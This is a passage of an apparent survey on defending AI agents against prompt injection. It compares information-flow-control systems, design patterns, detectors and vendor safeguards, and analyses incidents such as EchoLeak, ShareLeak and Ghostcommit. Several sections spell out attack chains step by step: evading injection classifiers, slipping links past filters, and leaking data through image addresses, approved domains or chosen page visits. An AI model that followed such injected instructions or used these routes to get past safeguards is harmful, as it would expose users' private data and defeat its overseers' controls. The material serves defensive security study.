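CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s for tracking secrets through programs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

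T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

So anything the agent writes after reading both the stranger's email and the payroll file is untrusted, and only people allowed to read both can receive it. This includes the agent's notes, which Wu and colleagues would label simply as coming from the model.

FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision and its details came from trusted data. A message can go out only if every recipient may read what it contains. The second rule limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. An attacker might still get the assistant to send the payroll file to the accounts staff, but not to an outside address. Designers can require a call to pass both rules or just one. If passing either is enough, a user can still deliberately send private data to someone new, as long as no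 untrusted text has influenced the decision.

These labels spread quickly. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so FIDES treats all of them as used. One untrusted message is then enough to block every consequential action for the rest of the run. FIDES delays this by hiding a value behind a variable name whenever showing it would make the context's label stricter. The planner can use the variable without seeing its contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also inspect them, but it then loses permissions.

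When a plan depends on what the untrusted text contains, the planner can receive a tightly limited answer about it. Suppose Dana wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her mail. The planner can query the quarantined model for whether there is one and require a yes or no. That answer carries one bit, too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planner read it and continue. A second query extracts the time and names, which go to the calendar tool without passing through the planner. A stranger can still put a false meeting in Dana's calendar this way, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

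Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and the benchmark's strongest standard attack. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES without its policy checks carried out 21, about the same as a simple defence that chooses the necessary tools in advance, and with the checks it carried out none. So hiding the text helped a great deal, but the guarantee came from the checks. This table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack:

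| Suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows after the agent has read untrusted text. The checks don't block those tasks, so using the variables only made them harder for GPT-4o.

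The attack was static, but that matters less here than it did for trained models because rewording the attack can't change a label. The labels are a bigger worry. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is sensible for an experiment, but a real firm doesn't know in advance where attackers will write.

The zero also depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own checks recorded three successes against FIDES, and 14 against a stricter version whose planner could never read a variable's contents. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded them. In some, the harness had blocked the action. In others, the policy permitted it, and in others, the injection had only changed some text, which FIDES doesn't guarantee to prevent.

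### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, also from Microsoft, think that tables like the one above are unfair to FIDES. Real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions. An undefended agent's usual score assumes that someone approves everything it wants to do, while FIDES gets no approvals at all. They propose counting the tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and give these results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo:

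| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| PRUDENTIA | 73% | 80% | 7 |

PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which then counts as trusted. If Dana's colleague emails her a list of ten tasks, Dana can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

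This is a fair way to compare agents for a firm that would otherwise insist on approvals, and by this measure isolating the plan makes an agent more useful. But the experiment assumes that people stop every attack they are asked about. Endorsement seems particularly risky because Dana may endorse an instruction she can't see, such as white text on a white background in an email, and the agent will then treat it as trusted.

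Extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 4 to 10 times as much under PRUDENTIA as under an ordinary agent with labels, but still only 4 to 6 US cents. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

### What each pattern gives up

A firm that needs an assistant for one job may not need a system as general as CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that each give something up to follow the same principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

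| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any response to what the actions return |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Changing the plan. An injection can still alter what a message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Free text from the documents, and any reading of them together |
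| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only by name | Planning that depends on the text |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that the planner didn't foresee. An injection can still alter what a message says |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into, say, a database query, then deletes the message | Details of the message that would have helped with the answer |

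Map-reduce can work well when the job suits it. For example, if an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files, a separate model can judge each file, and a hostile file can affect only its own classification. Of the six patterns, only context minimisation does much about text the user has pasted in.

The researchers apply the patterns to ten hypothetical products. They say an email and calendar assistant could use three of the patterns, but they suggest only the dual model pattern for a software engineering agent. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building narrower agents.

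### Screens, shells and web pages

AgentDojo's tools perform clearly defined actions, such as sending an email to a given address. Much of the work in 2026 has been about agents whose tools are not so clearly defined.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner has to write its whole program before seeing the screen, so the program includes branches for what might appear, and a quarantined model identifies which branch applies. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

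The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, and counted a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. They had also limited the ordinary agent to 15 steps, which lowered its score on the full benchmark to 38%, from a published 58%. The design therefore reduces performance considerably more than the 57% figure implies. It used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it calls the planner again at every step.

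An attacker can't add a step to these programs, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are little help because a click at the same point can have different effects depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and against a second model, and found attacks that got past both checks.

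Coding agents have a similar problem with the shell, which they use to run commands, because one command can start many other programs. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) monitor what a command does instead of predicting it. Their system records which files and websites the command reads and combines their labels. It applies file changes only after the command has finished and passed the check, and it checks network requests before they are sent. It also stores labels with the files, so text from a stranger remains untrusted when the agent reopens the file later.

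To test the system, Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls everything the model writes once it reads an injection, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists. All 51 attacks succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything, while none of 40 succeeded with FLOWSH and no human approvals. This is the clearest support so far for the harness view's prediction that a limit in code will block an action regardless of the model.

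On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, FLOWSH completed 62% of tasks without approvals, against 78% in the open sandbox. The model in these tests was GPT-6.2 Sol, so the drop isn't due to an old planner. When a person could approve blocked actions, FLOWSH completed 68% and needed about 0.4 approvals per completed task. Asking for approval of every command in the open sandbox took 9.7 per completed task. FLOWSH runs took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens.

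Kim and colleagues also wrote 17 office tasks, ran each three times and sorted the results by the data that the task required:

| Data the task required | Runs completed with approvals | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

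The numbers are small, but all of the losses came from tasks that mix strangers' text with private data. Most of what Dana wants from an email assistant involves tasks of this kind.

Someone has to tell an agent that uses a web browser which parts of a page to trust. A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, a customer's review and Dana's saved card number, all from one web address. In *SPIDES* (2026), Zverev, Kim and colleagues ask the operators of trusted websites to label each part. On 28 test sites with complete labels, their system blocked every attack and completed 67–86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But it treats unlabelled material on a trusted site as trusted and public, so if a shop forgot to label its reviews, any reviewer could give the agent instructions. It also isn't obvious why most operators would label their sites.

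Other projects try to preserve more of the agent's abilities when it has to read untrusted text. The system in *APPA* (2026), by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, starts a temporary copy of the agent to read the text, accepts only an answer in a fixed format, and then discards the copy, so the original agent keeps its permissions. They saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with utility between 64% and 91%. A compromised copy can still return a false answer in the permitted format. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using any tools its labels allow, whereas Willison's design would give it none.

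These designs don't seem to have become standard in widely used products. Kim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that coding agents rely mainly on approvals and fixed sandboxes, and their own system is a prototype. Zverev and colleagues likewise describe most of the defences in use as probabilistic. Some products may be exceptions, but after three and a half years the dual-model idea has evidently influenced research more than products.

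### Whether a better model would help

A model can be better at planning or better at resisting injections, and the two help with different limits.

Isolation clearly limits an agent less when its model plans better. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approvals than plain FIDES on GPT-4o (43% against 50%), but considerably more on GPT-5. In the computer-use experiments, changing the planner made a large difference, while changing the model that read the screen made little. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that CaMeL will limit agents even less as models improve at planning and writing code.

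Some tasks will still fail, however well the model plans. Without approvals, FLOWSH failed 21 runs of the office tasks, and in 18 of them it had blocked a network request or another call that needed approval. A better plan could avoid some of those blocks, but not when the task itself requires something the policy forbids, such as reading a stranger's email and then sending private data somewhere new.

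Resistance to injection matters most in the quarantined model, because isolation protects Dana's files but only that model's training protects the content of her summary. The kind of training also matters. Hermon and colleagues found that SecAlign models tend to drop suspicious text, which would be a serious fault in a model whose only job is to read.

Neither kind of improvement makes an open-ended request fit a fixed plan. If Dana tells her assistant to deal with whatever comes up, the next step has to depend on the mail. The harness can offer the planner a short list of possible jobs, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, and let the quarantined model choose among them. It can also ask Dana what to do, or let the planner read the mail and rely on its training, but in that last case the guarantee no longer applies. By Costa and colleagues' count, in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace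 tasks, but more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

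## Safeguards and limits placed around an unchanged model

Most products keep the ordinary agent loop, in which one model both reads strangers' text and chooses the next action, and add protections around it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for software designers, recommends combining several protections and assuming that some attacks will still succeed. Some of these protections work only if a model or a person judges text correctly. Others apply a fixed rule, as the strong harness view requires.

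### Marking and detecting untrusted text

Spotlighting is Microsoft's method for marking untrusted text. The harness changes the text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything marked in this way. Microsoft describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. The marker is random, because a stranger who knew it could type it into an email and make the untrusted part seem to end early, much as a typed quotation mark does in SQL injection.
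- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that "our prices have changed" becomes "our^prices^have^changed".
- Encoding turns the whole text into base64 or a similar code, which the model decodes as it reads.

Datamarking marks every word with its source, as ASIDE does, but without changing the network. Encoding is harder to forge because the harness also encodes any fake marker an attacker writes. But all three versions of Spotlighting only label the source of the text more clearly. The model can still follow the request for the payroll file after decoding it, and adaptive attacks have usually got past Spotlighting.

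A detector tries to find the injection before it can influence the model. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, which Microsoft keeps updating. When it flags text, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way. Microsoft's guide also recommends detectors that monitor the agent's behaviour, such as plan drift detection, which looks for steps that don't fit the task, like opening a payroll file while summarising email. That would work well for Dana's request, but less well if she had told the assistant to deal with whatever came up.

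False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless messages. In 10,000 messages, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one attack. A firm that has to check a hundred alarms to find one attack will be tempted to make the detector less strict.

### Confirmation and fixed limits

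Requiring confirmation leaves the judgement to the user. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. If Dana's assistant worked this way, she would have to send the payroll file herself for it to leave the firm. She would still have to notice a changed bank account number in a draft she had asked for. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also warns that too many alerts make users careless.

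Blocking the routes through which data could leak doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that leaked data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route. It has also blocked others, such as certain untrusted links. These blocks work no matter how the model was persuaded, but they cover only the routes that someone has thought of. Microsoft points out that an agent can leak one bit of information just by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can see the effect.

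Reduced permissions limit what an attacker can steal. An assistant often has all of its user's access, but Dana's firm could label the payroll file so that Copilot can't summarise it. Microsoft also recommends giving an agent each permission only while it needs it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that the only safe choice for coding agents that run unattended is a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys.

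OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, is meant to stop data theft at the end of an attack by limiting outgoing network requests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI's warning that injections can still appear in the material ChatGPT reads and make its answers less accurate.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's best-known advice on limiting harm is to avoid giving an agent what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An injection can steal data from an agent that has all three, such as Dana's assistant, and removing any one of them prevents this.

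Meta adapted the idea in October 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or some other reliable check should validate what it does. The main difference from the trifecta is in the last property, which covers deleting a file or paying a bill as well as sending data out. Here are both rules applied to five versions of Dana's assistant, assuming that nobody supervises it:

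| What the assistant can do | Lethal trifecta present? | Allowed by the Rule of Two? | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all mail, open files, send mail | Yes | No | Steal the payroll file |
| Read all mail and send mail, but not open files | Yes | No | Steal other messages |
| Read all mail and delete messages, but send nothing out | No | No | Delete an invoice |
| Read all mail and open files, but change and send nothing | No | Yes | Distort the summary |
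| Read mail from trusted senders only, open files, send mail | No | Yes | Break into a trusted sender's account |

In the second row, removing the file tool protects the payroll file, but the inbox also contains private data. In the fourth row, "send nothing" must also rule out images and links, or the trifecta remains.

Neither rule requires an estimate of how often attacks succeed. This makes them easy to apply, but it is also their main weakness, because they treat a model that follows one injection in two the same as a model that follows one in a million. An agent can also do harm with only two of the properties. For example, if an agent reads public web pages and posts to the firm's public account, a stranger might get it to post something libellous even if it has no access to private data.

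The Rule of Two applies to a session, so Dana's assistant could read mail in one session and send mail in another that starts with an empty context window. But if the harness copies the first session's notes into the second, it may copy the stranger's request too.

### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. Their example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It lists some ordinary tasks and claims that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked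 ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails about a new employee process.

They argue that a filter on incoming text usually won't catch an attack like this, because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the context needed to check it. A firm whose customer service staff can give refunds has a similar problem. It expects some customers to deceive them, so it uses software to cap the refunds. The cap limits the firm's losses even when staff don't spot the lie.

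OpenAI therefore looks for a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In Dana's case, the inbox is the source and the sending tool is the sink. The designer puts a control between them so that sensitive information can't go out silently.

Safe Url is OpenAI's control for web addresses, one kind of sink. Opening a page sends its full address to the server, so an agent can leak Dana's salary by requesting an address that ends with the figure. With Safe Url, the agent can open an address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler records public addresses, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations, so an address containing Dana's salary almost certainly won't be in its index. The product then prompts the agent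 to try another site, or warns Dana and lets her decide whether to open the address. A list of trusted sites wouldn't reliably prevent the leak, because many reputable sites have links that redirect to other sites.

Because the comparison with the index is a fixed rule, a more persuasive web page can't change the result. But the rule covers only leaks through the address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or another injection, and the stranger who asks Dana's assistant to send an email doesn't need a web address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved.

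In principle, the choice of page could also carry information. If an attacker published 1,024 pages and the crawler recorded them all, an agent's choice of one would convey 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Three such visits would be enough to convey a nine-digit number. This is much more awkward than stealing data with a single request, and an agent that opened a series of irrelevant pages might attract attention.

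Shadwell and Spânu also give training much of the credit. The attacks OpenAI sees most often try to get ChatGPT to send out secrets from a conversation. Most of those it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. OpenAI gives no numbers, and some successful attacks may have gone unnoticed. Still, this developer's account of real attacks supports the weak training view.

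They go further and expect a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, although they add that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than the strong training view. Firms cap the refunds that employees can give, so a model only somewhat harder to fool than a person would need a cap too.

### The same model with and without safeguards

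The best way to measure what safeguards add is to attack the same model with and without them. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8 in its May 2026 system card. These are the results when the model could reason before acting:

| Setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
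| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

In the browser results, safeguards greatly reduced successful injections by either measure. When the model answered without reasoning first, they cut the success rate from 17.8% to zero. The success rates for attempts count only injections that the model saw.

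The safeguards did much less in the other settings. In coding, they stopped about 70% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in 15 scenarios. In computer use, they made no clear difference to a persistent attacker. The extra breach in the table comes from a scenario in which one attempt in 200 succeeded with safeguards and none without. Safeguards had helped more in this setting with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, for which VentureBeat reported that they cut the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

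As in the September browser test, the attackers had worked against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how well the safeguards would do against attackers who had studied them.

Without safeguards, the newer Opus 5 let through 3.70% of attempts in the same browser test and less than 0.6% in the other two settings. In the browser test, adding safeguards to the old model worked better than switching to the new one without them, but the new model alone was more effective in the other two settings. The better protection for a firm therefore depends on what its agent does.

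Safeguards also don't remove the same share of attacks from every model. They cut the success rate of browser attempts against Claude Mythos Preview from 5.9% to 2.4%. Attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded far more often than that without safeguards, but less often with them. For Sonnet 4.6, safeguards only cut the rate from 50.7% to 23.6%. One firm's result with a safeguard is therefore weak evidence of how well the same safeguard would work around another model.

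### Why a detector is hard to assign to either view

The fall from 31.5% to 0.5% only partly supports the harness view. The model didn't change, but the safeguards include probes, which Anthropic describes as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations. Microsoft's TaskTracker, a research project, detects injections in a similar way. These detectors are themselves trained models that read the hidden states of the model they protect.

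If a probe can recognise an attack that then succeeds against the model, that is another sign that models contain information they don't use, as supporters of the training view suspect. Supporters of the harness view can reply that a detector is easier to improve, because improving it doesn't require retraining the main model or risk making it less useful. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the reduction comes from probes and how much from other protections, so the browser result can't settle the disagreement.

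The quality of the safeguards matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and compared two generations of safeguards around the same models. For Opus 4.5, the attacker's success rate was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The old safeguards included a detector but added very little protection.

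A detector's benefit also depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the model. If the two failed independently, a detector that missed 10% of attacks would reduce a 7% attack success rate to 0.7%. If they tended to fail on the same emails, the detector would help much less.

A safeguard around the model can still fail if it relies on learned judgement. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default, uses a trained classifier to decide which of the coding agent's commands may run, and ordinary code enforces those decisions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes an attack found by Rehberger, who says it gets past the classifier 80% of the time. In a few runs, the classifier let a malicious program start and then blocked the agent's attempt to shut it down.

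So whether a protection has to interpret the attacker's text matters more than whether it is inside or outside the model's weights. Auto mode's classifier has to interpret that text, while the Safe Url index doesn't.

### The same model in different harnesses

The Ghostcommit experiment kept the same model and changed the whole harness. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the academic ASSET Research Group hid instructions in an image in a software project. AGENTS.md, a text file of project conventions, pointed to the image. When a developer later asked for an unrelated feature, the agent read the conventions, followed them to the image, and found an instruction to copy the project's passwords and keys into the new code in disguised form. Anyone who could read the published code could then recover them.

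Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code review software, reports running an attack ten times in each of three coding tools, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet. The secrets leaked in every run in Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and in none in Claude Code. If those figures are right, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. But ten runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate as high as 26%, and this was a single attack, which an attacker could rewrite for Claude Code.

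*Shattering the 99% Security Illusion*, an essay on a personal website, treats the experiment as evidence that defence belongs in the harness, with fixed limits on tools. The result is weak support for that conclusion. Malwarebytes reports that in Claude Code the model read the instructions and refused, stating that it would be inappropriate to take the secrets, so a fixed limit doesn't seem to have stopped the attack. The model made a better judgement in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, but under the strong harness view, defences shouldn't rely on such judgements.

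The outcome also depended on the model. Hyrax reports that in Antigravity, Claude Opus followed the injected instructions but then detected the trick and deleted the result before finishing, while Sonnet leaked the secrets.

It isn't clear which part of the harness made the difference. Coding tools differ in their system prompts, which files they load, and how they present those files to the model, and Ghostcommit changed all of these at once. One plausible cause is the authority that a harness gives to convention files. *GitInject* (2026) studies agents that automatically review proposed changes to software. An outsider can include a file such as AGENTS.md in a proposed change, and the agent loads it as an authoritative instruction from its operator before it looks at the rest of the change. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy would then be more likely to obey the attacker. Simulated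 tests like AgentDojo miss this problem because they don't reproduce how these systems load files.

A more informative experiment would keep the model and its settings fixed and change one part of the harness at a time: the system prompt, the role tag on the convention file, or the agent's access to the file of secrets. The researchers would record both whether the agent tried to read the secrets and whether the secrets leaked. If a different tag made the agent stop trying, the harness would have helped by giving the model better information. If the agent kept trying but couldn't open the file, the protection would come from the access limit and should also hold for a model that is easier to trick.

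## What attacks on deployed products show

Security researchers also attack assistants that companies sell, and some of their reports trace every step from a stranger's message to the stolen data. Such reports can show which part of the system failed and what the vendor changed afterwards.

### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in May, and the details became public in June. Copilot answers questions by searching the firm's mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the model underneath as GPT-4 and describes a chain with six links:

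1. Copilot had to retrieve the email. Aim Labs wrote a long one with many sections, each headed with a common office topic such as leave of absence, so that it would match many different questions.
2. Microsoft's XPIA classifier, a detector for injections, missed the email. The instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient, and the text never mentioned an AI.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context window, put it at the end of a web address, and left the email out of its list of sources.
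4. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link. Another standard notation got through.
5. The researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which the browser loads without a click.
6. The browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the service passed the data to the attacker's server.

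The researchers worked on the later steps of the attack one at a time. They first got a link past the filter, then turned it into an image, then searched the approved domains for one that would forward a request. Layers of defence can therefore add less protection than they seem to. Suppose each of three layers takes 100 tries to beat. An attacker who must beat all three at once might need a million tries, but one who can see which layer stopped the last attempt needs about 300.

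Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, and outsiders know what it changed only at second hand. The case study *EchoLeak* gives these changes, which it describes as reported or recent:

| Link | Where the failure lay | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a stranger's email | Harness | An option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts |
| Missing the injection | A trained detector in the harness | None |
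| Following the instructions | Model | None |
| Letting the link through | Harness | Removal of the unusual notation from incoming content |
| Loading the image | Harness | Removal of embedded images from incoming content |
| Forwarding the data | Harness | None |

The attack needed all six failures, so it would not have worked if GPT-4 had ignored the email. Four of the failures were in ordinary software and only one was in the agent's own model, but this count is weak evidence about the cause because it depends on how finely we divide up the software.

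GPT-4 may not have been able to recognise the email as an attack by its source or style. An employee who asks about leave may well want Copilot to use a guide that arrived by email. However, answering a question about leave never requires putting a secret at the end of an image's address, so a model with better judgement could have refused to write such an address. Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the firm directed the model to private data inside it. A system like FIDES, which tracks who may read each piece of data, could block the leak however the email was worded, if it treated loading an image as sending a message.

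The filter and the list of approved domains are awkward for the harness view because they were fixed rules and still failed. The filter didn't cover one notation, and the list included a service that defeated its purpose. Salesforce had a similar problem in September 2025, when researchers stole customer data from its Agentforce product in an attack they called ForcedLeak. According to O'Reilly, the data went to a domain that was still on Salesforce's approved list although its registration had expired. The researchers had bought it for about five dollars. A programmer can correct a mistake like this completely, but only after someone finds it.

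EchoLeak's pattern was also familiar. Willison (2025) wrote that a dozen products had already leaked data through links in much the same way.

### ShareLeak

ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) was a vulnerability in agents that firms build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Capsule Security reported it on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. In the attack, an outsider types instructions into a SharePoint form field. When the agent processes the form, it follows those instructions instead of its own rules and sends data out through a connected email tool. Microsoft's entry, reproduced in STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and records no exploitation.

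This chain is much shorter than EchoLeak's because the agent could already send mail, as Dana's assistant can, so the attacker didn't need a trick with images. A detector protects users only if the harness stops the action it flags, and according to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, this product's defences "detected but did not block" the leak.

Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data theft. Hackread's opinion piece *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* says that the patch fixed the specific vulnerability, but that an agent with the same permissions could still be steered into exposing data through Outlook. Both may be describing the same result. If the agent still reads strangers' forms and sends mail, an attacker who finds another way to inject instructions can still use it to send out data.

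The public record classifies ShareLeak as command injection, which is closely related to SQL injection. stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) defines command injection as software building a command from outside input without neutralising the special elements in it. An ordinary sentence in a comment field has no special elements to neutralise, so the label could lead security staff to expect the kind of fix that the NCSC warned doesn't exist.

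Capsule found a similar flaw, PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce, where the instructions arrived through a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario. It also made human confirmation the default for the agent's email actions, a broader fix because it applies however an attacker words the instructions. This safeguard depends on someone reading the message before approving it.

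### Cases where the model had little chance

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an employee clicks an ordinary-looking link, and Copilot's search page takes its request from the link's URL. An attacker wrote that request, but the harness presumably passed it to the model as the employee's own. If so, a model that followed its role tags perfectly would have obeyed it. Better training on the instruction hierarchy can't fix this, although a model might still refuse the request because of what it asks for.

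SearchLeak sent data out by a route much like EchoLeak's. TechRadar lists the other two weaknesses as a timing flaw in how the page handled HTML and a Bing service that an attacker could use to fetch an address. Bing's domain was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft says its blocks cover known methods of data theft. A year after EchoLeak used Teams to send data out, SearchLeak used Bing, another trusted service. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers in early June, before the disclosure.

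The July disclosures about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, have even less to do with a failure of the model. In an earlier attack called ClaudeBleed, another extension in the same browser could give Claude instructions. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that this wasn't enough. The extension waits for a click before it starts one of nine tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, but doesn't check that a person made the click, so another extension can forge one with six lines of code. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the researchers complained that the fix still didn't restrict who could request these tasks.

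The attack requires a malicious extension that can run code on Claude's website. By default the user also has to approve the task, but it runs without asking for approval if the user has chosen "Act without asking" (The Hacker News, 2026). Strictly speaking, this isn't indirect prompt injection, because Claude doesn't mistake data for an instruction in either mode. The harness presents the task as the user's request, and Claude carries it out. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped it with three other July attacks under a headline that attributed all four to the same flaw. All four may involve giving an agent too much access, but fixing the confusion between instructions and data would not have stopped this one.

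Poisoned memory, another of the July topics, involves both the model and the harness. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and trusts it weeks later in an unrelated task. Dana's assistant, for example, might save a false bank account number for a supplier in March and use it in May. The model shouldn't treat the text as reliable when it first reads it. But when the harness later returns the text as the agent's own memory, without its source, the model has much less evidence for judging whether to trust it. A harness could prevent some of this by storing the source with each memory, as FLOWSH does with files.

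### Attempts by real attackers

Researchers found EchoLeak, ShareLeak, SearchLeak and the Claude for Chrome flaws. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Evidence about real attackers comes mostly from searches of the web.

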